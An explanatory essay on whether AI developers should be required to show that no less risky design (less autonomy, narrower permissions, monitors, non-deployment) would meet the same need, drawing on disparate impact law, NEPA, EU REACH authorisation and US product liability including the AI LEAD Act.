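# Requiring AI developers to show that no less risky design would meet the same need

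## What the test asks and where it comes from

An alternatives test is a legal test of whether something less harmful than a given activity would meet the same need. American discrimination law, American environmental review and European chemicals law each contain one. A regulator who applied such a test to artificial intelligence would ask a developer what the system is for and whether a different design could do the same job with less risk. This differs from testing whether the system is safe enough, and a developer could pass either test and fail the other.

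"Design" has to cover more than the trained model. Suppose a company wants software that repairs bugs in its code. The developer proposes an agent, an AI system that works through a long task by itself, and plans to let it run overnight with permission to change the live product and use the internet. This proposal is the baseline design, which a regulator compares with the alternatives. The developer could swap in a less capable model. It could keep the model but reduce its autonomy by having an engineer approve each repair. It could narrow the permissions by giving the agent a copy of the code and no internet connection. It could add a safeguard, such as a monitor that halts the agent after a suspicious command, or limit access by selling only to customers it has vetted. Only the first option changes the model, so a test confined to models would miss the others, some of which may cost the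 least.

The developer could also decline to build or release the agent. This non-deployment option is equivalent to the "no action" option that environmental law has long required agencies to study.

### The five parts of an alternatives test

Any alternatives test has to settle five things, and a legislature that leaves one of them vague hands it to the courts.

The need is the purpose that both the baseline design and any alternative must serve. If the need is "repair bugs", every variant above qualifies, but if it is "repair bugs at night with no engineer awake", the version with human approval is excluded before anyone has assessed its risks. This is why parties argue so hard over the wording.

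A rule also has to define which alternatives count. It might include only products already on the market, or also designs that the developer could build with reasonable effort. It also has to say whether non-deployment counts. Strictly speaking, not releasing the bug-fixing agent meets the need only if human engineers can do the work instead, so regulators who want developers to study that option have to require it separately.

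Comparing the harm from different designs requires a measure of harm, and often more than one. For example, a monitor that reads everything the agent does may lower the chance of sabotage but expose the customer's private code to a second system. Someone then has to decide whether that design is less risky overall.

The party with the burden of proof must establish a point and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Inconclusive evidence therefore blocks a release if the developer must prove that no safer design would meet the same need, but allows it if a regulator or an injured person must prove that a safer design exists. A law can also split the burden and move it between the parties at different steps. Where evidence about rare and severe failures is thin, as it usually is for new AI systems, the burden of proof may decide more cases than the other four parts of the test.

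The last choice is what happens if a better alternative exists, and the three existing regimes differ most on this point. The law might require the developer only to publish the comparison, or it might make the developer liable to the people harmed, or withhold permission to release the system.

### Disparate impact: liability for refusing an alternative

Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, and it is unlawful if whoever uses the rule cannot justify it. Nobody has to prove intent to discriminate. The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The employer required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The Supreme Court found that neither requirement was significantly related to job performance and that both fell more heavily on Black applicants and employees. This account of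 the ruling comes from *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that is hostile to the doctrine as enforced until now.

In *Griggs*, the Court considered whether the employer could justify the practice. Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, it introduced a separate step about alternatives. In a passage that did not decide the case, the Court remarked that even if the employer justified the practice, a worker could still win by pointing to another selection method that served the employer's interest without a similar racial effect. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), this remark became the standard framework, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991.

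The statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, and it works in three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by demonstrating an alternative practice that the employer "refuses to adopt".

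The first step also sets the baseline, because the worker must isolate the practice that causes the harm. If the elements of the employer's decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the whole process counts as one practice. An AI hiring tool that chains several models together would raise the question of whether its elements can be separated.

Congress did not define "alternative employment practice" but referred to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before a Supreme Court decision made such claims harder to win. Black and colleagues explain that, on the strictest reading, the alternative must work equally well for the employer and harm the disadvantaged group less. They treat two models as performing equally well if their scores on a chosen metric, such as accuracy in predicting loan defaults, are within a small margin ε of each other on the same test data. The less discriminatory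 model is the one with the smaller gap in selection rates between groups. So if a lender's model approved 60% of men and 40% of women, and another model within the margin approved 55% and 45%, the second would be a less discriminatory alternative. This comparison is simple because anyone with the outcome data can calculate the harm as a single number, but no comparable number exists for the chance that a bug-fixing agent will misuse its permissions.

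Housing law follows the same three steps, though the last differs somewhat. Under the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) rule *Discriminatory effect prohibited*, which was still in force in July 2026, the claimant must first prove that a practice "caused or predictably will cause" a discriminatory effect, so a claim can rest on harm that has not happened yet. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest, with evidence that is not "hypothetical or speculative". The claimant can still win by proving that another practice with a less discriminatory effect could serve that interest. Title VII also requires that the employer have refused the alternative, but the HUD rule has no such requirement.

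For credit, the test was in the official interpretation of the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, quotes it in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026): a practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a "legitimate business need that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. This is the closest American version to the question for AI developers, because it puts the need and the alternative in one sentence. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test from *12 CFR Part 1002* in April 2026, as part of a federal retreat from disparate impact that also includes a proposal by HUD (2026) to repeal its housing rule and the Office of Legal Counsel's narrow reading of Title VII.

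### Environmental review: a duty to study, with no duty to choose

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. These actions can include licensing a private project such as a nuclear power plant. Section 102(2)(C)(iii) originally required the statement to discuss "alternatives to the proposed action" but did not define "alternatives", as Kanatas and Smith note in *The Heart of the Matter* (2016).

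Congress rewrote the clause in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. An agency must now analyse "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are "technically and economically feasible" and that "meet the purpose and need of the proposal". The statute itself now refers to the need, which previously came from regulations and court decisions. It also names the no-action alternative and requires the agency to analyse any negative environmental impacts of not going ahead.

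Almost from the start, federal courts had treated "no action" as part of the analysis. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the court said that agencies must take account of all possible approaches, "including total abandonment of the project". The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees NEPA, later explained why in its guidance, under the question *What does the "no action" alternative include?* No action gives decision makers a benchmark for judging the size of every other option's effects, and the Council wanted it analysed even when a court or Congress had ordered the agency to act. The Council also said that the analysis should include the predictable effects of inaction. For example, if refusing permission for a railroad would lead someone to build a road and send trucks down it, the agency should count the truck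 traffic as an effect of no action.

That instruction applies well to the option of not deploying a system. Developers may argue that holding a system back achieves nothing because a competitor will release a similar one. A NEPA-style analysis would require the developer to put that prediction in writing and defend it. If the prediction is right, non-deployment avoids less harm than it seems to, but the argument is weaker if the developer is only guessing that a rival system will appear.

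For decades the Council's regulations called alternatives the "heart" of the impact statement. According to Kanatas and Smith, the regulations required agencies to explore all reasonable alternatives rigorously, explain briefly why they had eliminated any, and include options outside their jurisdiction. The Council withdrew the regulations in 2025, leaving the statute and each agency's own procedures in place. Even under the fuller rules, the courts applied a "rule of reason". In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the nuclear regulator did not have to consider every conceivable alternative.

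NEPA imposes a procedural duty and does not require an agency to pick any particular alternative, even the least harmful. One appeals court said the law forbids "uninformed", rather than "unwise", decisions. A judge can hold an environmental impact statement inadequate if the agency ignored a reasonable option, but an agency that has properly studied a cleaner option may reject it.

AI regulators would inherit a less obvious difficulty from NEPA practice. Kanatas and Smith complain that courts, and the Council itself, confused alternatives with mitigation measures, which reduce the harm of the project as proposed. They think mitigation is the more useful half of an impact statement because it consists of modest changes that an agency can readily make. A monitor added to the bug-fixing agent could count as either an alternative or a mitigation measure. Regulators would not need to distinguish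 the two if they treated safeguards as part of the design, so that the agent with a monitor is a different design from the agent without one.

### REACH: permission that can depend on having no alternative

The third regime, the European Parliament and Council's Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 (REACH), applies before harm occurs. It lets the European Union place substances of very high concern on a list called Annex XIV. These include substances that cause cancer and those that persist in the environment and build up in living things. After a listed substance's "sunset date", nobody may sell or use it without an authorisation from the European Commission, except for certain exempted uses.

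The aim of Article 55 is to control the risks properly and progressively replace the substances with suitable alternatives where these are "economically and technically viable". Every applicant must therefore analyse the alternatives, their risks and the feasibility of switching. How the Commission uses that analysis depends on which of two routes the application takes.

Under Article 60(2), the Commission must grant an authorisation if the risk from the applicant's use is "adequately controlled", even if a safer substitute exists. The Commission cannot grant authorisation on this ground for the listed carcinogens and similar substances for which nobody can determine a safe threshold, or for substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic.

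Those cases, along with any others that fail on adequate control, fall under Article 60(4), which lets the Commission grant an authorisation only if socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk and "there are no suitable alternative substances or technologies". Even enormous benefits are therefore not enough if a suitable substitute exists. Under Article 60(5), the Commission judges suitability partly by whether switching would reduce overall risk and whether the alternative is technically and economically feasible "for the applicant". The phrase "for the applicant" could matter a great deal for AI, because a safeguard that a large laboratory can easily afford might be too expensive for a small one.

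Each authorisation also has a review period, and a holder who wants to keep it must update the analysis of alternatives. If a suitable substitute has appeared by then, the holder must submit a plan and timetable for switching to it. This review may be the most useful part of the regulation for AI, which changes so fast that a comparison of designs that was accurate at release could be out of date within months.

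### The three regimes compared

NEPA requires an agency to study alternatives but lets it choose among them. Disparate impact law lets a defendant act but can impose liability if a less discriminatory practice was available. Under Title VII, the employer must also have refused to adopt that practice. Under REACH, regulators can deny permission in advance.

| Part of the test | Disparate impact law | NEPA | REACH authorisation |
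|---|---|---|---|
| Need | The defendant's legitimate business or other interest | The purpose and need of the proposal | The function of the substance in the applicant's use |
| Set of alternatives | Other practices that serve the same interest | A reasonable range of feasible options, plus no action | Substances or technologies that are feasible for the applicant |
| Comparison of harm | Size of the disparity between groups | Environmental effects of each option | Overall risk to health and the environment |
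| Burden of proof | Claimant on disparity, defendant on justification, claimant on the alternative | Agency prepares the study; a challenger must show in court that it falls short | Applicant must submit the analysis and make the case for permission |
| Consequence if a better alternative exists | Liability, under Title VII only if the employer refuses it | None, provided the agency studied it properly | Refusal under Article 60(4); no automatic bar under Article 60(2) |

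A fixed risk limit is an alternative to comparing designs. A system passes if its risk stays below a set ceiling, such as a maximum yearly probability of a serious accident. It can pass even if a safer design would cost nothing extra, and it fails if it exceeds the ceiling, even if nobody can do better. The adequate-control route in REACH comes close to this.

Cost-benefit analysis compares an activity's total benefits with its total costs, including harm. A risky design can pass because its benefits are large. If the analysis compares several designs, it selects the one with the greatest net benefit, which may not be the least harmful. Article 60(4) requires an applicant to pass both a version of this calculation and an alternatives test.

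## The case for making developers prove it

American discrimination law mostly leaves it to the person suing to find a less harmful alternative. A rejected loan applicant who reaches the third step of a lawsuit must show that the bank could have used a better model, usually without access to the bank's data, computers or staff. Black and colleagues argue that companies using algorithms for housing, employment or credit should instead have to search for less discriminatory models before deployment and adopt the viable ones. If someone sued, the company would have to show how it had searched.

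### Equally accurate models can treat people differently

Many models usually perform equally well on a prediction task but treat individuals or groups differently, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Black and colleagues illustrate it with two credit models that are both 80% accurate, only one of which selects men much more often than women. Making a model fairer therefore doesn't always make it less accurate, though people often assume it does because they think a prediction problem has one correct model.

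An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Five men and five women apply for a loan, and three of each would repay it. Each model makes two mistakes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about men | Approves one who would default | Approves one who would default and rejects one who would repay |
| Mistakes about women | Rejects one who would repay | None |
| Accuracy | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
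| Men approved | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Women approved | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

A lender that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either model. Model B makes as many mistakes as Model A, but one of them affects a man instead of a woman, and the gap in approval rates drops from 40 percentage points to zero.

The same reasoning applies to larger populations. For any given error rate, there are many ways to distribute the errors among applicants, and these can produce different selection rates. Unless a company happens to have chosen the model with the smallest disparity, a similarly accurate model with less disparity should exist. Finding the least discriminatory model is hard, but improving on the baseline is much easier, because developers already train many candidates with different inputs and settings to compare their accuracy, and could compare their disparities at the same time. An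 independent monitor did this for the lender Upstart and found several alternatives that it considered viable. The improvement may be small, though, since an accurate model has few errors to redistribute.

### From a better model to a legal duty

Employment and housing law both require the defendant to show that its practice is necessary, so the legal half of the argument depends on what "necessary" means. Black and colleagues argue that a model is not necessary if the company could have found an equally effective, less harmful one with reasonable effort. Multiplicity makes it likely that such a model exists, so a company that never looked cannot show that its model was necessary. The standard framework leaves it to the claimant to show that an alternative exists, although some courts in the 1970s required the defendant to show that none did.

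Under this proposal, a company would have to prove that it made a reasonable search for a better model. It would not have to prove that none exists, which might be impossible. This is a lighter burden than the one in Article 60(4) of REACH, which allows permission only if there is no suitable alternative. A claimant could still win by identifying a viable model that the company had missed.

The duty requires a company to have four processes:

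1. It collects or infers the demographic information needed to measure disparities, and protects that information from other uses.
2. It measures disparate impact before deployment and continues to measure it afterwards.
3. It searches for less discriminatory models during development, and again if a disparity appears later. It also records when it stopped searching and why it thought it had done enough.
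4. It decides when to adopt an alternative and puts that alternative into use.

Black and colleagues would presume that a company has failed in its duty if it cannot show that it has these processes or does not disclose how they work. A company could have all four and still carry them out badly, so it must also take reasonable steps. This raises the question of how much it should spend.

They give several partial answers. A company cannot object that it has already paid to deploy the worse model. It should make any investment that reduces the disparity and pays for itself, such as collecting extra data that also improves accuracy. It should follow practices that independent research has found effective, and a court could compare its spending with that of its competitors. The company should spend more when the disparity is more severe.

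Some of these searches take little effort. Developers already use software to adjust a model's settings automatically, and adding a measure of disparity to that process would be practically trivial. In research on American tax audits, models had smaller disparities when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud, a change that required no new data.

Black and colleagues would also put the duty into new regulations. They complain that most proposals for audits and impact assessments require a company to document a disparity but not to act on it. If the company also had a duty to search for alternatives, it would know what to do next.

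### Asking for the least harm instead of an acceptable amount

Environmentalists made a broader version of this argument decades earlier, without relying on a theorem about models. Mary O'Brien, a botanist and activist, set it out in her book *Making Better Environmental Decisions* (2000). She criticized risk assessment, in which an agency estimates how much of a pesticide or pollutant is safe and then permits that much. In an earlier essay, *Risk Assessment in the Northern Rockies* (1993), she objected that risk assessors study the damage from business as usual and ignore how little damage people could do. She also asked whether anyone can decide what risk is acceptable for someone else.

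O'Brien proposed "alternatives assessment", which compares several ways of reaching a goal and gives priority to the least harmful. Branden Johnson, a research scientist at New Jersey's environmental agency, quoted her description of the underlying concept in his 2001 review of the book: "no risk is acceptable if there are better alternatives". Two people who disagree about how many cancer cases a society should tolerate can still agree to choose the option that causes fewer.

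Acceptable levels can also depend heavily on the assumptions used to set them. *Beyond Democratization Of Risk Assessment*, a 2001 talk published by the Science and Environmental Health Network, gives the example of dacthal, a herbicide found in eastern Oregon wells in the mid-1980s. Concentrations reached 431 micrograms per litre, not far below the Environmental Protection Agency's draft guidance level of 500. In 1987 the agency set a new level of 3,500. It used the same 1963 rat study, but now assumed that only adults would drink the water and reduced the safety factor from 1,000 to 100.

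The talk also describes a case where comparing alternatives seems to have worked. Members of the Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides, where O'Brien was staff scientist from 1983 to 1990, had won five court rulings against herbicide plans for forests in the Pacific Northwest. The courts eventually stopped the Forest Service from spraying at all in Washington and Oregon. When the agency asked how it could avoid another lawsuit, the coalition told it to develop a credible plan that used as little herbicide as possible and to assess that plan alongside the others. The coalition drew on the experience of managers who already ran forests without herbicides, and the agency chose a plan very similar to the low-herbicide one. This is one case, told by a participant, and because the agency had just lost the right to spray, the court orders may have mattered as much as the comparison.

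*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) makes a complaint about AI risk assessment similar to O'Brien's. It argues that the usual definition of risk, probability multiplied by impact, fails for the most advanced models because they bring "unknown unknowns". If nobody can calculate whether a model's risk is below a ceiling, it looks more practical to ask whether a safer design would do the same job.

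Johnson's reply to O'Brien applies here too. Comparing alternatives means predicting the harm from each, so the uncertainty that undermines an estimate for one option also affects the others. A comparison also has more variables to manipulate than a single estimate, and a company could delay protective measures until it was complete. He adds that some remedies, such as asbestos removal and steam cleaning beaches after oil spills, have turned out worse than the original problem. He still thinks that reviewing more than one option would, on balance, improve decisions. He also reports that reputable risk assessors think their methods are best at estimating relative risk, which helps O'Brien's case more than he acknowledges. An engineer may not know how likely an AI agent is to cause a disaster but still have good reason to think that removing its internet connection makes one less likely.

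However, her approach does not fully avoid the question of acceptable harm. The 2001 talk concedes that if there are no feasible alternatives, the answer can be "an unqualified 'Yes'". An alternatives test with no other limit would therefore let a developer release a very dangerous model as long as nobody could build a safer one that met the same need. To address this, the talk proposes starting with a public goal and asking whether the activity is necessary to reach it. For AI, the comparison would then include non-deployment from the start.

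### Which reasons carry over to catastrophic risk

The strongest reason for applying the duty to misuse or loss of control is that developers hold the relevant information. An outsider cannot see which designs a laboratory tried and rejected. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the legal duties of companies building the most advanced systems, describes their testing and safety practices as often highly opaque. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which examines states' duties under international law, draws a similar point from Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice in a dispute over French nuclear testing. He reasoned that the party causing the threat of irreversible damage should bear the burden of proof, because it may hold most of the information about that threat.

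Developers also have a motive to search badly for less risky designs. ChemSec, which campaigns against hazardous chemicals, argues in *How to find and analyse alternatives in the Authorisation Process* (2018) that REACH applicants have an incentive not to review alternatives thoroughly, because they can lose their permission if a suitable substitute exists. The presumption that Black and colleagues propose would work against an AI developer that kept no record of a search, but less well against one that carefully documented a search of unpromising designs.

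Black and colleagues also argue that searching for alternatives costs least during development, when the company is testing variants anyway. They expect the extra computing costs to be modest because lenders and employers mostly use relatively simple models. This argument holds only partly for advanced AI. Training a second frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, just to see whether it is safer would cost far more, but changing the setup around a trained model is often cheap. The developer of the bug-fixing agent, for example, could test it with and without internet access, or with an engineer approving each repair, without training anything new. A duty to search is therefore easier to defend for permissions, monitoring and access than for whole models.

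The moral argument that a developer cannot justify a risk it could easily have avoided also carries over, and applying it does not always require estimating the probability of a disaster. Suppose two versions of the agent repair bugs equally well and differ only in that one has an internet connection. The connection adds danger without helping to meet the need. The designs are harder to compare when each is safer in some respects, as with a monitor that reduces sabotage but also reads private code.

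Multiplicity is harder to apply to dangerous capabilities than to discrimination. It shows that developers can redistribute a model's errors among people without losing accuracy, so a less discriminatory alternative probably exists even if no one has looked for it. No comparable result shows that every capable model has an equally capable alternative that is less likely to help someone build a weapon, and sometimes the dangerous ability and the useful one are the same. A developer that says it searched and found no safer design might therefore be telling the truth, whereas a lender that says it found no less discriminatory model would deserve more suspicion.

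A disparity in selection rates also shows up in ordinary test data, so a company can check whether an alternative has reduced it. It may not be able to do this for rare and severe harms. Black and colleagues want the effort to rise with the severity of the harm, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies established safety engineering to frontier AI, points out that the severity appears infinite if a deployment has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. A duty that grew with severity would then have no obvious limit.

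### Who makes the argument for advanced AI

Few writers propose requiring developers of advanced AI to compare designs and show that no less risky one would meet the same need. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 contains only parts of this test.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* comes closest to this requirement on the burden of proof. It argues that states should not authorise AI products until developers fully understand the potential adverse effects, including any existential threat, and that risks can be effectively addressed only at the design stage. It concedes that reading the precautionary principle as reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. It also asks the developer to prove something about one system, without comparing it with others. This is stricter than an alternatives test in one respect, since perhaps no developer could show that it fully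 understands a frontier model, while many could show that they had tried safer configurations.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* draws instead on a British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Those responsible for a hazard must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This closely resembles the alternatives test, since someone who could have chosen a safer design at little extra cost has not met the standard. ALARP also limits how far the duty extends, although the developer still has to weigh costs against a risk it may be unable to estimate.

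In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for a narrow system that detects defects in X-ray images of welds. They compared a human inspector at £350 per image, a fully automated classifier, and a hybrid that sends an image to an inspector when the classifier predicts one of the two more serious defects. They tested the classifier on 246 images. For each true condition of a weld, they multiplied the probability of each output by the cost of the decision it would lead to, including the cost of a failure after a missed defect. They assumed that the inspector never makes mistakes, which made the human option as strong as possible.

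The best option depended on how many of the welds were sound and what defects the others had. If every defect were porosity, a less serious flaw, the hybrid would be best when more than 82.4% of the welds were sound. If every defect were a crack, the threshold would be 87.2%. So a developer could not have named the least risky design without knowing where customers would use it. The exercise shows that a company can compare an AI system with a human doing the same job, but this comparison was possible only because Di Francesco and colleagues could put a price on a failed weld.

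Frontier developers generally use other methods. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they most often set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. Many also rely on marginal risk, the difference between a system's risk and that of a chosen baseline, such as human performance. The baseline need not be a design the developer could have built instead. Other researchers look for safer designs without proposing that the law require them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI".

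### Non-AI options and non-deployment

Some recent work on less advanced systems goes further and treats not using AI as a safety measure. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviews 100 empirical studies of AI and people under 18. Saha, Yu and Wang conclude that when safeguards cannot control a system's risks, limiting its release, not deploying it or using something other than AI should count as "legitimate safety measures" that governance enforces. They acknowledge that this is not common commercial practice.

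Their example is child welfare, where some agencies use models to predict which children are at risk. The alternatives in the studies they reviewed include more support for caseworkers, decisions by teams, and direct resources for families. These might serve the need, which is to protect children, without any prediction. A search among equally accurate models would never find them. Black and colleagues accept this point and write that a non-algorithmic alternative may often be the most effective way to reduce a disparity.

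The review also gives a reason not to assume that a safeguard makes a design safer. Of the 52 protective measures that Saha and colleagues catalogued, researchers had evaluated only 13, and 24 others had only been proposed. If a developer defends its baseline design with an untested filter, a regulator has little basis for ranking that design above a non-AI option.

Their recommendation is still narrower than a strict alternatives test. It applies only when a developer cannot adequately control the risks, while the strict test would also reject a tolerably safe system if a safer one met the same need.

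For the most advanced systems, the main objection to a strict duty is the loss of benefits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper about AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across many tasks, grants that never building such a system would prevent its harms, but rejects that course because it would give up massive benefits, such as higher living standards and deeper knowledge. Supporters of the duty can accept that those benefits count and still ask which of them depend on the design a developer wants to release. If a less autonomous system could bring most of the same medical discoveries, their value would not justify the additional autonomy.

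## The case for a weaker duty: publish the alternatives, or let a challenger prove one

A strict duty could keep a useful system off the market while a regulator decides whether a safer design would do the same job. Two milder rules avoid that delay. A disclosure rule makes the developer publish its comparison of designs and then lets it choose any of them. A liability rule lets the developer release the system without comparing designs, but makes it pay damages if the system hurts someone who can prove that a safer design was available.

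### Impact statements for algorithms

An early proposal for disclosure concerned police software that predicts where crimes will happen or who might commit them. In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, Selbst (2017) warned that such systems could wrongly associate dark skin with a higher threat, and that maps based on old crime data could lead to more arrests for nuisance crimes. He proposed that police departments write "algorithmic impact statements", modelled on the environmental impact statements that NEPA requires. A department would evaluate how well each available option worked and how it might discriminate, and the public could comment.

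Selbst did not think constitutional limits on policing, or even a new discrimination law, would solve the problem. Neither the public nor the police knew how discriminatory the systems were, because a department focused on crime control had no incentive to pay to find out. A legislature that lacks this information can't easily decide what to ban, but it can make departments collect it. He conceded that a mostly procedural rule might not stop a department "determined to discriminate", and called it a first step towards deciding whether to intervene further.

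The same reasoning applies to advanced AI. Many safeguards are untested, as Saha and colleagues found for young users, so a law requiring a particular one today might mandate something that does not work. If every developer published the designs it compared and why it rejected some, regulators would learn which comparisons are possible before making any of them binding.

Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, turned the idea into a procedure for public agencies. An agency would review a system before acquiring it, disclose what it planned to use and invite comments. People could then challenge the agency on due process grounds, and the agency would have to renew its assessment later. The early review matters because an agency that has already signed a contract and retrained its staff will find it much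 harder to decide against using the system.

Government policymakers and company boards were both taking up impact assessments by 2021, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Moss, Metcalf and colleagues, 2021). But an assessment can describe one system's risks in detail without mentioning any other way to do the same job. Only some of the rules that followed call for a comparison with alternatives.

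### What US agencies have to compare

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) came close to an alternatives test in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum covering AI that could affect people's safety or rights. An agency had to document the system's purpose and expected benefit, preferably with measurements such as shorter waiting times. If it could not measure the benefit, it was supposed to show that AI was "better suited" to the task than "alternative strategies".

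This was a weak comparison. The sentence about alternatives applied only where measurement was not feasible, so an agency with good figures on waiting times could arguably skip it. The comparison was also about which option suited the task better, and a riskier system can suit a task better than a safer one. The memorandum dealt with risk in a separate cost-benefit rule, under which an agency should not use the AI if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks.

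In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced this memorandum and another on buying AI, according to the law-firm note *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The new version applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB kept the impact assessment but dropped the reference to alternative strategies. An agency must now compare the expected benefit with "existing agency processes" and document the potential effects of "using or not using AI". The minimum practices no longer include the rule against using AI whose benefits do not outweigh its risks. Instead, an official must sign to accept the risk.

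The new wording is clearer in one way, because the comparison with existing processes applies whether or not the agency can measure the benefit. It also resembles NEPA's no-action alternative. But it leaves out the alternatives between the current process and the proposed system. A child welfare agency could compare a predictive model with its present caseworkers without considering hiring more of them or using a model with a narrower role.

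Neither memorandum requires an agency to publish the full assessment. The 2025 memorandum requires public summaries when an agency waives a safeguard or decides that a presumptively high-impact use is not high-impact. Agencies must also list their AI uses publicly, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires a separate entry for each high-impact use. Outsiders can therefore find out that a system exists without learning what the agency compared it with.

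These rules bind federal agencies that use AI and place no duty on the companies that develop it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to private companies, but only when they handle personal data. Before processing data in a way likely to put people at high risk, an organisation must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. A less intrusive way of achieving that purpose would count against the processing, but the organisation does not have to publish the assessment.

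### Making the injured person prove a safer design

American product liability law has its own alternatives test. The best-known version is section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 2(b), a product's design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and if leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". The Restatement is not binding by itself, but courts in many states follow this rule or something close to it. Courts in other states let claimants win without proving an alternative.

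Suppose the bug-fixing agent deletes a customer's records overnight. The customer sues and argues that the developer could have given the agent a copy of the code, so that an engineer could install the finished repairs in the morning. The customer can have an expert explain how this would have worked and doesn't need to build a prototype. The court then weighs the safety gained against the cost and any loss of usefulness. The developer might reply that its customers needed repairs to go live at night, and the parties would again be arguing about the need. The alternative design must also have been feasible when the developer sold the agent.

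Comparing designs is easier in court than before release, because the court knows what went wrong. It can ask whether a particular change would have prevented the accident, without ranking every design by overall risk. Developers whose systems cause no harm never have to defend their designs. This is probably the best practical argument for liability, since a regulator reviewing every release would spend much of its time on systems that would never hurt anyone.

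When HUD adopted its housing rule in 2013, it explained that making the claimant prove a less discriminatory alternative meant that neither side had to prove a negative. A defendant that had to prove no better practice existed would have to rule out options nobody had thought of yet. This would be even harder for an AI developer, which can combine models, permissions, safeguards and customer restrictions in countless ways, whereas a claimant would need to find only one combination that works.

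This is a good argument against making developers prove that no suitable alternative exists, as Article 60(4) of REACH appears to do. It is much weaker against the duty that Black and colleagues propose, which requires proof only of a reasonable search. A legislature could also limit the alternatives to a list that the developer could work through, such as safeguards that competitors already use. Proving a negative is difficult here because the set of alternatives is left open, and putting the burden of proof on the claimant is only one way to solve that problem.

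No court seems to have decided yet whether the maker of a chatbot or AI agent should have adopted a particular alternative design. The closest cases come from Florida. In one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

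In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, which is an argument for a design with narrower permissions. However, Florida's Supreme Court had declined in 2015 to make claimants prove a reasonable alternative design, so neither case depended on such proof.

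### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would write the reasonable alternative design into federal law for AI. Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill that September. It would let injured people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a product so defective that it was unreasonably dangerous.

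The bill's clause on defective design nearly copies the Restatement. The claimant must prove that, when the developer sold or distributed the system, a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that omitting it made the system not reasonably safe. There is an exception if the design is "manifestly unreasonable". The law firm Leake & Andersson points out in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that the bill does not expressly define this term. The Restatement's commentary illustrates a similar exception with an exploding cigar. A court might condemn that product without asking for a safer version because it is so dangerous and so useless, but few AI systems would be that easy to classify.

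The bill's definition of "design" suits AI fairly well. It includes the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model), and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product. A claimant could therefore argue that the developer should have trained the model differently or tested it for longer. An internet connection or a built-in monitor would probably also count as a characteristic of the product. It is less clear whether selling only to vetted customers would, because that changes who gets the product rather than the product itself.

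The drafting also leaves unclear when the claimant has to prove an alternative. The clause covers claims that a system is "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design", but it refers to the ground for careless design. The phrase "unreasonably dangerous" comes from the fourth ground, under which a developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". If courts followed the cross-reference literally, a claimant with no alternative design to offer could avoid the requirement by suing on the fourth ground, which may not be what the sponsors intended.

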